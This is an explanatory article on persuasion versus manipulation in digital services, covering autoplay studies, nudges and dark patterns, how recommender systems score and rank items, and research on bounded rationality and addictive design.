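# Persuasion and manipulation in AI-driven digital environments: autonomy, limited rationality and the design of recommender systems

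## Basic ideas about influence, choice and recommender systems

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a digital service, such as the videos on a home page or the posts in a social feed. Recommender systems, the menus, buttons and default settings around them, and more recently chatbots together affect much of what people watch, read and buy. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about when that influence is legitimate persuasion and when it is manipulation. They also disagree about whether the design of a digital service can be right or wrong in itself, or only how people use it.

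A woman sits down in the evening to watch videos and decides to stop at eleven. At eleven one video ends, and the next begins a few seconds later. She watches it, then the one after that, and is still watching at half past twelve. Nobody has threatened her or told her anything false, and she could have ended the session with one tap. She liked most of what she saw, but she had decided to stop at eleven and didn't.

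In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app what made them feel more or less in control of their time there. Thirty-two answers concerned autoplay, the feature that starts a new video when the last one ends, and 87 per cent of those described a loss of control. One respondent wrote of "'Just one more' which becomes a couple hours".

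*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial of whether autoplay keeps people watching, which a feeling of lost control does not show. The participants were 76 moderate-to-heavy Netflix viewers in the United States. Netflix turns autoplay on by default and starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. Half the participants turned the feature off for 10 to 17 days while the other half kept it on, and the researchers compared everyone's viewing records with those of the previous six months. Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes less a day on average and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between items grew by only about 24 seconds. The group was small and the trial short, but a slight pause seems to have been enough to let people stop. Before the trial, though, the participants had generally felt in control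 of their Netflix time, and they disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects.

The woman's evening raises three questions. Was the influence on her persuasion or manipulation? How much of the outcome came from the limits of her own rationality, such as being tired at midnight and bad at weighing tomorrow morning against the next ten minutes? And is the design itself at fault, whatever a particular viewer does with it? European regulators have begun to say that the design is at fault. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported preliminary findings that accused Facebook and Instagram of addictive design. Yet some users want what autoplay gives them. In design sessions with 13 YouTube users, Lukoff and colleagues found that people who had come for something specific, such as a recipe, wanted more control, while people who wanted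 to relax were happy to let the app take over.

### The main terms

A recommender system usually works in more than one place on a service. *WatchLens* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing such systems, reports that on a video platform the home feed determines where a user enters and the watch page determines how the session unfolds. The woman's extra ninety minutes came from the watch page, where the software ranked possible next videos by predicting what she would do with them. Companies that run recommender systems usually try to increase engagement, which includes clicks, shares, comments and time spent. Reed Hastings once counted "Snapchat, YouTube, sleep" among Netflix's competitors when he was head of the company.

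Choice architecture is the way somebody selects, orders and presents options to a person who has to choose. Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A Review of Nudges*, describe it as "the structure of the decision context". In a food delivery app, it includes which restaurants come first, which dishes have photographs and what tip the payment screen suggests. Every app has a choice architecture, since something has to come first. Autoplay makes watching the default, so it takes effort to stop.

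Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons and evidence to assess. An example would be a message at eleven o'clock that showed the woman how long she had been watching and when her alarm would go off, then left the decision to her.

Coercion is influence by force, or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom are coercing the hospital. The word "acceptable" matters because people under coercion nearly always have some alternative. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that someone facing a legal penalty can still pay the fine, go to jail or try to flee. Coercion is normally open, since a threat works only if the target knows about it.

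Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, either by lying or by misleading them without saying anything untrue. Sunstein gives the example of advertising an airline ticket at "just $199" without mentioning fees that bring the total to $299, which any booking website could also do.

Manipulation is harder to define. A working definition is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that misuses the way a person decides. Philosophers disagree about what this misuse involves. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it is trickery, and others that it is pressure too weak to count as coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a digital example from a newspaper report about internal Facebook documents. According to the report, the company could work out from posts and pictures when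 teenagers felt "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements. An advertiser who used it to show a girl an offer of diet pills at such a moment would be manipulating her on most accounts. Deception also fits the working definition, and Susser and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation.

Nudges and dark patterns are both features of a design. A nudge is a feature of a choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or making them much more costly. One example is a default setting that silences a phone at eleven unless its owner changes it. The term comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who add that the intervention "must be easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in *What Is a Nudge?*). Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes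 an option.

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. UChicago News describes a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel. Thaler and Sunstein call this kind of needless friction "sludge".

Autoplay shows that a design can be both a nudge and a dark pattern. It looks like a nudge because it changes behaviour predictably, forbids nothing and can be stopped with one tap. But it also keeps people watching for longer than they meant to, so *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* classes it as a dark pattern that captures attention. The categories overlap because a nudge is defined by how it works and a dark pattern by how its outcome compares with what the user wanted. How easy autoplay is to avoid also depends on whether the viewer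 wants to stop one episode or turn the feature off permanently, which is harder. Netflix introduced a setting to turn it off in 2020 but put it only in the browser version, and 92 per cent of the participants in the trial usually watched on a smart television.

Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their life by their own reasons and values. Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited time, attention, information and computing power.

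### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Suppose the woman wakes up tired and calls the video service manipulative. She may mean that autoplay belongs with flattery, guilt trips and nagging rather than with honest argument, or that somebody has wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) distinguishes these claims. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

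People can agree on whether a design is acceptable but disagree on the identification question of whether it is manipulative. For example, a user might install an app that dims her screen and slows videos from eleven o'clock, so that carrying on becomes dull. Much like autoplay, the app works on her habits and inertia and gives her no reasons. Two of her friends might both approve of it. One might call both designs manipulative but object only to autoplay, because the app serves her own plan. The other might say that the app does not manipulate her at all, since she chose it and knows how it works.

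The definition of manipulation limits what can be said about whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then the only legitimate influences are rational persuasion and perhaps some coercion. That would condemn many ordinary influences, such as dressing up for an interview or putting a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, so they have to narrow the definition or weaken the claim that manipulation is always wrong. A common way to weaken it is to hold that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. On this view, an interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is does something regrettable but justified.

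Scholars also disagree about whether manipulation should be defined as wrong. Calling an act cruel condemns it, and "manipulative" may work the same way. Sunstein thinks it does not, and prefers to define manipulation before asking when it is wrong, partly because a doctor or a spouse might manipulate someone for that person's own good. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, present a related argument from the philosopher Allen Wood. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, the answer that it is manipulative seems informative, but it would explain much less if "manipulative" meant "influential in a bad way". However, people who call an influence manipulation in everyday speech are nearly always complaining about it, and a wholly neutral definition leaves out that criticism. It would also leave open what makes the bad cases bad.

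Researchers who want to measure manipulation must first decide what counts as manipulation. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument. The report acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, so its survey of the evidence on AI also covers kinds of persuasion that some people would regard as neutral or even beneficial.

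### How the debate arose

The ancient Greeks already distrusted sophists, who used rhetoric to bend audiences to their will. But until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation for its own sake, and most of the early work came out of practical disputes.

One debate was about whether advertising manipulates consumers. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Later that decade, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising can be manipulative when it offers no information. In 1997 Michael Phillips accepted that some advertising is manipulative, but gathered a large body of evidence that critics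 had greatly overestimated its power. Claims about recommender systems now face the same empirical doubt.

In medicine, a patient's consent to treatment is supposed to be the patient's own, and most medical ethicists hold that manipulation can invalidate it. Ruth Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 history of informed consent was one of the first works to discuss manipulation at length. They describe a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has neither persuaded nor coerced the patient, and Faden, Beauchamp and King call such in-between cases manipulation.

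Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) moved the argument to governments and employers. It started from the psychological idea that people make predictable errors and are swayed by small features of a setting. Thaler and Sunstein argued that whoever designs a form or a cafeteria will sway people anyway, so designers might as well do it for people's benefit. The book was a popular success and, as Congiu and Moscati note, inspired policy makers in many countries. It also prompted a long debate about whether nudges manipulate people. For example, patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, so a surgeon can steer them by choosing which of the two true statements to use. Philosophers still don't agree on when that is manipulation.

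The internet gave persuaders data about individuals. Sunstein opens his book with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed. It did, and publication of the results caused widespread alarm. In 2018, a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users and hoped to target voters by personality. The following year, Susser and colleagues published their account of "online manipulation", which they defined as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They argued that digital services are unusually well suited to it. Unlike a roadside billboard, an app can adapt to each user and keep learning from that person's responses. One of the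 central questions in the collection Jongepier and Klenk edited in 2022 is whether this is a new phenomenon or old-fashioned manipulation with better tools.

Three books followed in 2025. In *Manipulation*, Noggle argues that manipulators work by inducing mistakes, which may be false beliefs, unfitting emotions or failures to act on one's own better judgement. The last kind resembles the woman's lapse on the sofa, though it is debatable whether autoplay induced that lapse or merely allowed it. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a strict definition and holds that it is often bad but not inherently so, because it also works as a "lubricant" in social life. Sunstein's book is concerned with law and proposes a right against manipulation, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough.

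*Captive Minds* (2026), by the Israeli philosophers Avishai Margalit and Assaf Sharon, takes a darker view. According to Michael Ignatieff's review, *Mass manipulation* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), its central idea is that manipulation is "noncoercive compulsion", a way of dominating another person's will that need not involve lying. Margalit and Sharon admit that it is difficult to say when ordinary social influence becomes control of that kind.

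## How a recommender system decides what a person sees next

Details vary between companies, but a typical recommender system narrows a huge pool of items to a short list in four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws this account from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

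### The four stages

Moderation starts with every item on the service. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the company's rules, such as pirated films or nudity, and flag some others so that a later stage can rank them lower. The remaining items form the pool that the system may recommend from. This pool is usually the same for everyone, whereas the later stages depend on the user.

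Candidate generation cuts the pool to about 500 items that might interest a particular user. The pool can contain billions of items, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so this step has to be quick and rough. On a service where people follow accounts, the candidates may simply be recent posts from those accounts. YouTube's home page and Instagram's Explore view use a small, fast model that does roughly what the ranking model does, but less accurately. An item removed at this stage cannot appear, even if it would have scored well later.

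In the ranking stage, the system gives each candidate a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user at this moment, then sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score.

Re-ranking adjusts that order based on the list as a whole. The ranking stage scores each item separately, so posts about a single political story that provokes many comments could fill the top of a feed. To prevent this, Instagram's Explore view penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear close together. The user sees the items at the top of the final list. A separate recommender system picks the advertisements that appear among them.

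X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed example because it published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, describes a system that gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35, with the other 15 held as spares in case a final check removes some. An author's second post keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, so that one prolific account cannot take over the feed. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it published, an objection several readers raised in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

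### How the system scores an item

To score a post, the system uses machine-learning models trained on past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share it, and how long she will look at it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's summary of the question behind these estimates: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Nobody has to define "similar" in advance. In 2018, Black Netflix users noticed that the service kept recommending films with several Black characters. Netflix replied that it did not ask users their race. The software had apparently found a pattern in viewing records that correlated with race, without anyone telling it to look for one.

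The system then combines the predictions into one number. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified version of the formula, which Brown reproduces:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that this user will like this post if she sees it. The last three terms are penalties based on the probability that the post belongs to a category the company wants to discourage. The numbers in front are the weights.

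Suppose a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about a school closure are the two candidates for the top of a woman's feed. The estimates below are invented, and viewing time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Photo: estimate | Photo: points | School post: estimate | School post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
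| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Viewing time | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.05 | | 1.50 |

She is four times as likely to like the photo as the school post, but the school post comes first. Likes earn the photo only 0.30 points more, because a like has a weight of 1. The school post gains 0.70 points from a slightly higher chance of a share, 0.80 from an extra twelve seconds of expected viewing, and 0.45 from comments. The penalties reduce its lead by 1.20 points, which is not quite enough to change the order.

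If the company lowered the weight on shares from 10 to 3, the photo would win by 0.98 to 0.94, even though the woman and the posts were the same. Companies set these weights differently. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube favours watch time, that Facebook has varied the weights by user, and that Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm find the weights that best improve one overall measure, such as whether users keep coming back.

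The weights in X's code include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post, according to Social Media Today. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The readers who concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes were therefore mistaken. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like would raise it. X also keeps changing the weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the one for "not interested" from about −43 in August 2026 to nearly −56 in December.

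### What twelve seconds of viewing can mean

All these predictions come from behavioural signals, the recorded actions from which a system infers what a user wants. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it. It may only have caught his eye, though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have hated it but kept watching, or he may not have been watching at all because his wife started talking to him. The system records twelve seconds in every case and will probably show him more videos of that kind.

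Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feels ashamed of having bought another pack. To find out, Sen wrote, we need "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". Brown is especially concerned with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. At half past eleven the woman on the sofa wanted the next video and also wished she didn't, but her viewing record shows only that she wanted it.

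A company could reply that it sees thousands of actions, which together are far more informative than one cigarette. Better signals do help. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a match but clicks through one video after another of people talking about it. Counting clicks would make those videos look popular, so in 2012 YouTube began to use watch time as well, even though this immediately cut views by 20 per cent.

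More data also reduces the effect of accidental signals, such as those caused by a talkative spouse. It doesn't correct for habits people regret, because someone who stays up too late every night leaves a long, consistent record that looks like a preference for doing so. YouTube concedes that "not all watchtime is equal", and also gives the example of someone staying up late watching videos. Irritation causes a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a survey of 715 X users, which found that the feed tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' stated values, partly because people respond to what angers them.

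A model may correctly predict that the woman will watch another episode. Sen objects to treating that prediction as evidence that she wants another episode. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes the same point about the most explicit signal, a click on a thumbs-up icon, which she calls "a very remote proxy for people actually liking something" in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022).

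Platforms know about this problem, and Thorburn and colleagues stress that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". One correction is the penalties in the formula. Platforms can also survey people about whether they want more of a certain kind of post and use the answers in ranking. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. In a Lawfare article, a group that includes Instagram policy staff argued that critics who look only at engagement miss much of how ranking works. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the published formulas partly support their claim. Still, *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes the core of most social platforms' ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement, with the other terms added to it. Brown acknowledges that asking people also has limits, since many users never use the controls they already have.

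### The interface and how companies test it

Ranking determines which item comes next, and the interface determines what the user has to do to see or avoid it. Infinite scroll, notifications and defaults, like autoplay, make it easier to carry on than to stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Notifications reach her after she has left the app, and Twitter has chosen them with the same kind of score that ranks a feed. Defaults determine what happens if she does nothing. X, for example, opens on the "For You" feed unless she switches to the accounts she follows.

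The interface also affects the signals. If designers enlarge the "like" button, people press it more often and each like reveals less about what they value. Thorburn and colleagues note that Instagram adjusts its weights for this reason.

Companies commonly choose between designs by A/B testing. They divide users at random into groups, show each group a different version, and compare the groups on a measure such as minutes watched. Because chance decides who sees which version, a large enough difference must come from the design. The Netflix trial used the same method, but its researchers wanted to know whether people would watch less.

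A video service might test autoplay countdowns of three, five and ten seconds on 200,000 users each. If the five-second group watches the most, the service makes five seconds the standard. Five seconds may be long enough for people to read the next title and get interested, or too short for them to find the remote control and stop the next video. The company can't tell from the test which explanation is right, and it doesn't need to know to choose a countdown.

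Software can run much of this process without anyone looking at the individual results. One method, the multi-armed bandit, keeps sending more traffic to whichever option has performed best so far. According to JOPR, X's code includes an optional bandit for trying out little-seen posts, as well as a way to withhold a fixed share of posts from viewers for experiments. X had both switched off in the published version.

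A/B testing can produce a dark pattern that nobody set out to build. Suppose a designer moves the "cancel subscription" link to make the page look tidier, and cancellations fall. The new page wins the test even if customers stayed only because they couldn't find the link. But people choose what the test measures. If the company had counted complaints, or asked customers a month later whether they had meant to stay, the old page might have won.

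### Language models in ranking and explanation

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now changing parts of this process. In January 2026 X published a version of its feed that ran on the same architecture as Grok, xAI's chatbot, and said it had adapted the ranking model from Grok-1, an earlier language model. A chatbot uses this architecture to predict the next word from the words before it, while X uses it to predict from a person's past interactions whether they will like, reply to or report a post. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) described the change as a replacement for hand-written rules, which is true of the predictions. The code released in August shows that the weights are still explicit settings, which X can change at will.

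X also uses Grok to classify posts. Replies raise a post's score, which gives users a reason to seek them. Mick reports that Grok now labels posts that push people to reply. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count in ranking, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force.

Language models can also write the reasons that users see beside a recommendation. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested how much the wording matters. Their 529 participants stated what they wanted in an instant coffee or a hotel, then chose among four matching products, two of which had a verified environmental feature such as recyclable packaging. A language model wrote an explanation for each product. When the explanations only mentioned the environmental feature,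 participants rated them more highly than explanations that left it out, but their choices hardly changed. The share who chose one of the greener products was 69 per cent when the model framed the same information more persuasively and 67 per cent when it appealed to what other people do.

All three versions gave the same facts about the products, so the difference came from the presentation. A company could run the same comparison for any goal, using a language model to generate as many wordings as the company wants to test.

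Such explanations may also be inaccurate about the ranking, because a model that writes a reason after the system has picked an item does not necessarily describe how the system picked it. Halimeh and colleagues dealt with this by tying each explanation to participants' stated preferences, which were what their recommender used. That is much harder on a social feed, where the ranking depends on dozens of predictions and on patterns of similarity that, as Brown points out, even the engineers rarely know.

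## How limited attention, knowledge and self-control leave users open to steering

No viewer can compare everything that a recommender system could show her. Herbert Simon built a theory of choice around such limits in the 1950s, when economics assumed a decision-maker who knows every option, works out what each would lead to and picks the best. As Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) summarise his idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, people's rationality is bounded because they cannot fully model their surroundings, compute the probabilities, remember all their opportunities or predict what each action will bring.

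People can still choose sensibly within these limits. One way is satisficing, Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose the woman on the sofa wants a comedy that lasts less than two hours, and three films on the page would do. She takes the first one she sees, which is sensible because a longer search would use up part of her evening. But whoever arranged the page has settled which of the three she watches, a power they would not have over someone who compared everything.

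The power to order options can serve the user. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that people with limited cognitive resources may find it easier to choose in line with their own goals once a recommender system has filtered out irrelevant options. Someone who satisfices benefits or suffers depending on how well the options are ordered.

### Predictable errors and the two-system picture

From the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied heuristics, the mental short cuts people use to judge and choose, and biases, the systematic errors these short cuts produce. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 per cent among people who had seen 10 and 45 per cent among those who had seen 65. Their estimates shifted towards the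 irrelevant number they had seen. A crossed-out "was £80" beside a price of £45 may work in the same way.

A bias pushes most people in the same direction, so a designer can plan for it. Random errors would be of little use to a designer because they would cancel out across users.

Writers on nudging often explain biases by dividing mental processes into two groups. *Nudging the sharing of data in a fair way* (Loi, Galletti and Dehaye, 2019) describes System 1 as fast, automatic, associative and effortless, and System 2 as slow, controlled, effortful and rule-following. On this account, many nudges and dark patterns work by triggering a System 1 response before System 2 comes into play. Kahneman made the division famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), though he called the two systems fictitious characters.

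Critics deny that the features divide neatly into two sets. In 2018 the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that a process can be automatic in one respect and controlled in another. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear quickly and without effort, but does it on purpose and can stop. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend a two-process theory, had accepted in 2013 that most of the listed features merely tend to occur together, and they based the distinction mainly on whether a process needs working memory. Some of the supporting evidence has also weakened. In 2017 Kahneman admitted that he had trusted studies that were too small, in which barely noticed cues seemed to change people's behaviour.

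A quick response is therefore poor evidence that a digital design has bypassed someone's reason. A user who closes every pop-up within half a second may be following a settled and sensible policy. Examining which of the user's limits a design relies on, and how, is more informative.

### Three limits at work online

People have limited attention, so they respond to what comes first and what stands out. Loi and colleagues mention pop-ups that offer notifications, with a "yes" button in a brighter colour than the "no" button. A visitor taps the bright button to get back to the article behind the pop-up, and then receives notifications for months. She did this without forming a false belief or weighing the choice. Loi and colleagues think that the colour of a button, or the time it takes to reach a setting, tends to affect what data people share more than the terms and conditions do, since few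 people read those.

Defaults are powerful because of inertia: people tend to keep whatever setting they find, even when it does them no good. An office can save paper by setting its printers to print double-sided, because few employees will bother to change the setting. A platform can collect more data by making sharing the default. Autoplay makes continuing the default, so the same inertia keeps a viewer watching.

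Self-control is weakest when a reward is close and the downsides of taking it are spread over later hours. Natasha Schüll, a scholar of media and culture who spoke to Euronews (2026), compares social media to slot machines, which also deliver unpredictable rewards and rapid feedback. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals keep pressing a lever at a high rate if food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. In a feed, perhaps one post in ten delights the user, and she cannot tell in advance which. Each swipe takes a second and might bring a good one, so she never reaches a point where stopping is clearly better. Infinite scroll also removes the bottom of the page, where she might have paused.

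The European Commission argued in February 2026 that TikTok's constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

Because these features usually come together, DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* treats addictive design as a property of a whole service, in which autoplay keeps a session going, notifications start the next one and the company's data about the user inform both. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* describes Alberto Monge Roffarello and Luigi De Russis's typology of 11 patterns that capture attention, including "casino pull-to-refresh", where the user drags the screen down to see whether anything new appears. Their definition requires that the design hold people "against the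 person's will", so the same infinite scroll could qualify for a user who wants to stop but not for one who is happy to keep scrolling.

### What is established about addictive design

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published *Addictive online design*, a review of the evidence, in November 2026. The review's summary separates questions that public debate tends to merge, including why companies use such designs, which psychological mechanisms make them effective, whether they lead to problematic use and which policies help. The summary is firmer about the mechanisms than the consequences. It sets out to explain why the designs are effective, but calls problematic use and risks to wellbeing "potential" and acknowledges gaps and points of debate.

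An expert commission in *The Lancet Psychiatry* took a similarly balanced view that month. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), the commission estimated that problematic internet use may affect more than 10 per cent of the world's population, but warned that studies define and measure it differently. Such use is associated with poor sleep, anxiety and depression, but the causation could run either way. The commission concluded that individual vulnerability and weak self-control cannot explain the problem alone and that design can play a significant part. It is harder to say how large that part is. In *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, Flayelle and colleagues call research on how design affects users' control "underdeveloped".

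ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank critical of regulation, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that these design features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "excessive" use might cover books and television. Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, accepts some regulation of design but thinks that European law puts too much blame on autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications, and too little on the personal and social causes of compulsive use.

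ITIF is right about the diagnosis, since the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. But people can spend longer on an app than they want to without having a disorder. Researchers can measure this directly by offering people a way to use the app less and seeing whether they take it.

### An experiment with phone limits

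Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They recruited Android users through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had everyone install an app that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app. When the time ran out, participants had to stop and usually could not lift the limit until the next day. They were not paid to set limits.

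One experiment gave a group of participants a tool for limiting their own phone use. In that group, 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept those limits into the final weeks, which people who already used their phones as much as they wanted would have had no reason to do. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps studied for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 16 per cent. The effect declined only slightly with time, so novelty probably does not explain it. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

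A separate randomised treatment tested for habit. Participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the next three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues then used both results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured 22 minutes because, in the model, overuse today strengthens the habit and so raises use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade, so it deserves less confidence than the measured effect.

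The experiment measured the effect only in volunteers, during the first months of the pandemic. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and suspect that a tool without that help would have a smaller effect. The experiment did not isolate any design feature. It established a gap between planned and actual use, which could exist even on an app with no autoplay or infinite scroll.

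Four years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the same data in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*. In their model, self-control problems affect participants unevenly, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent and more than an hour for another 32 per cent. They still consider it a key challenge to distinguish addictive features from those that are simply engaging. The Netflix trial comes closer to doing this because it changed a single feature, but it was small.

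### When more engagement means less benefit

People could overuse even a service whose owners cared only about their users' good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a kind party host. When a guest empties a bowl of crisps, the host refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away.

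Their model follows a user through a stream of items. It has four variables:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to her while she still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item carries her on to the next one by impulse, whether or not she wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

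A session has two phases. In the first she watches items that she values, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each leaves her better off by v̄ − W. In the second she has had enough but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. The table shows four cases with W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5.

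| Content | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

In the two middle cases, the company records the same rise from 10 items to 14, but the user is better off in one and has lost most of her benefit in the other. An A/B test that counts items cannot distinguish them. If the company keeps making its content more moreish, her sessions lengthen to 15 items and her benefit falls to exactly zero. If it goes one step further, she deletes the app, and the company loses its most engaged user without warning.

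Moreishness isn't always bad. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, more moreish items are also more valuable to the user, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, then diverge. The researchers borrow the labels "system 1" and "system 2" without relying on the psychology behind them, so criticisms of that psychology don't undermine their model.

The model simplifies by leaving out habits and assuming that the user correctly estimates what a visit will be worth to her, whereas the control group in the phone experiment slightly but repeatedly underestimated its own future use. It also treats the user's reflective judgement as her real preference, which is debatable. Someone might thoroughly enjoy an evening of videos and reproach herself only because she thinks a serious person would have read a novel. Behavioural data cannot settle whether second-order desires deserve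 this authority, because that is a question about autonomy.

### Short cuts that work, and nudges that give reasons

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that research on biases has made people look more foolish than they are. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all the Germans answered correctly. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and chose the city they recognised. This works because people hear more about large cities than small ones.

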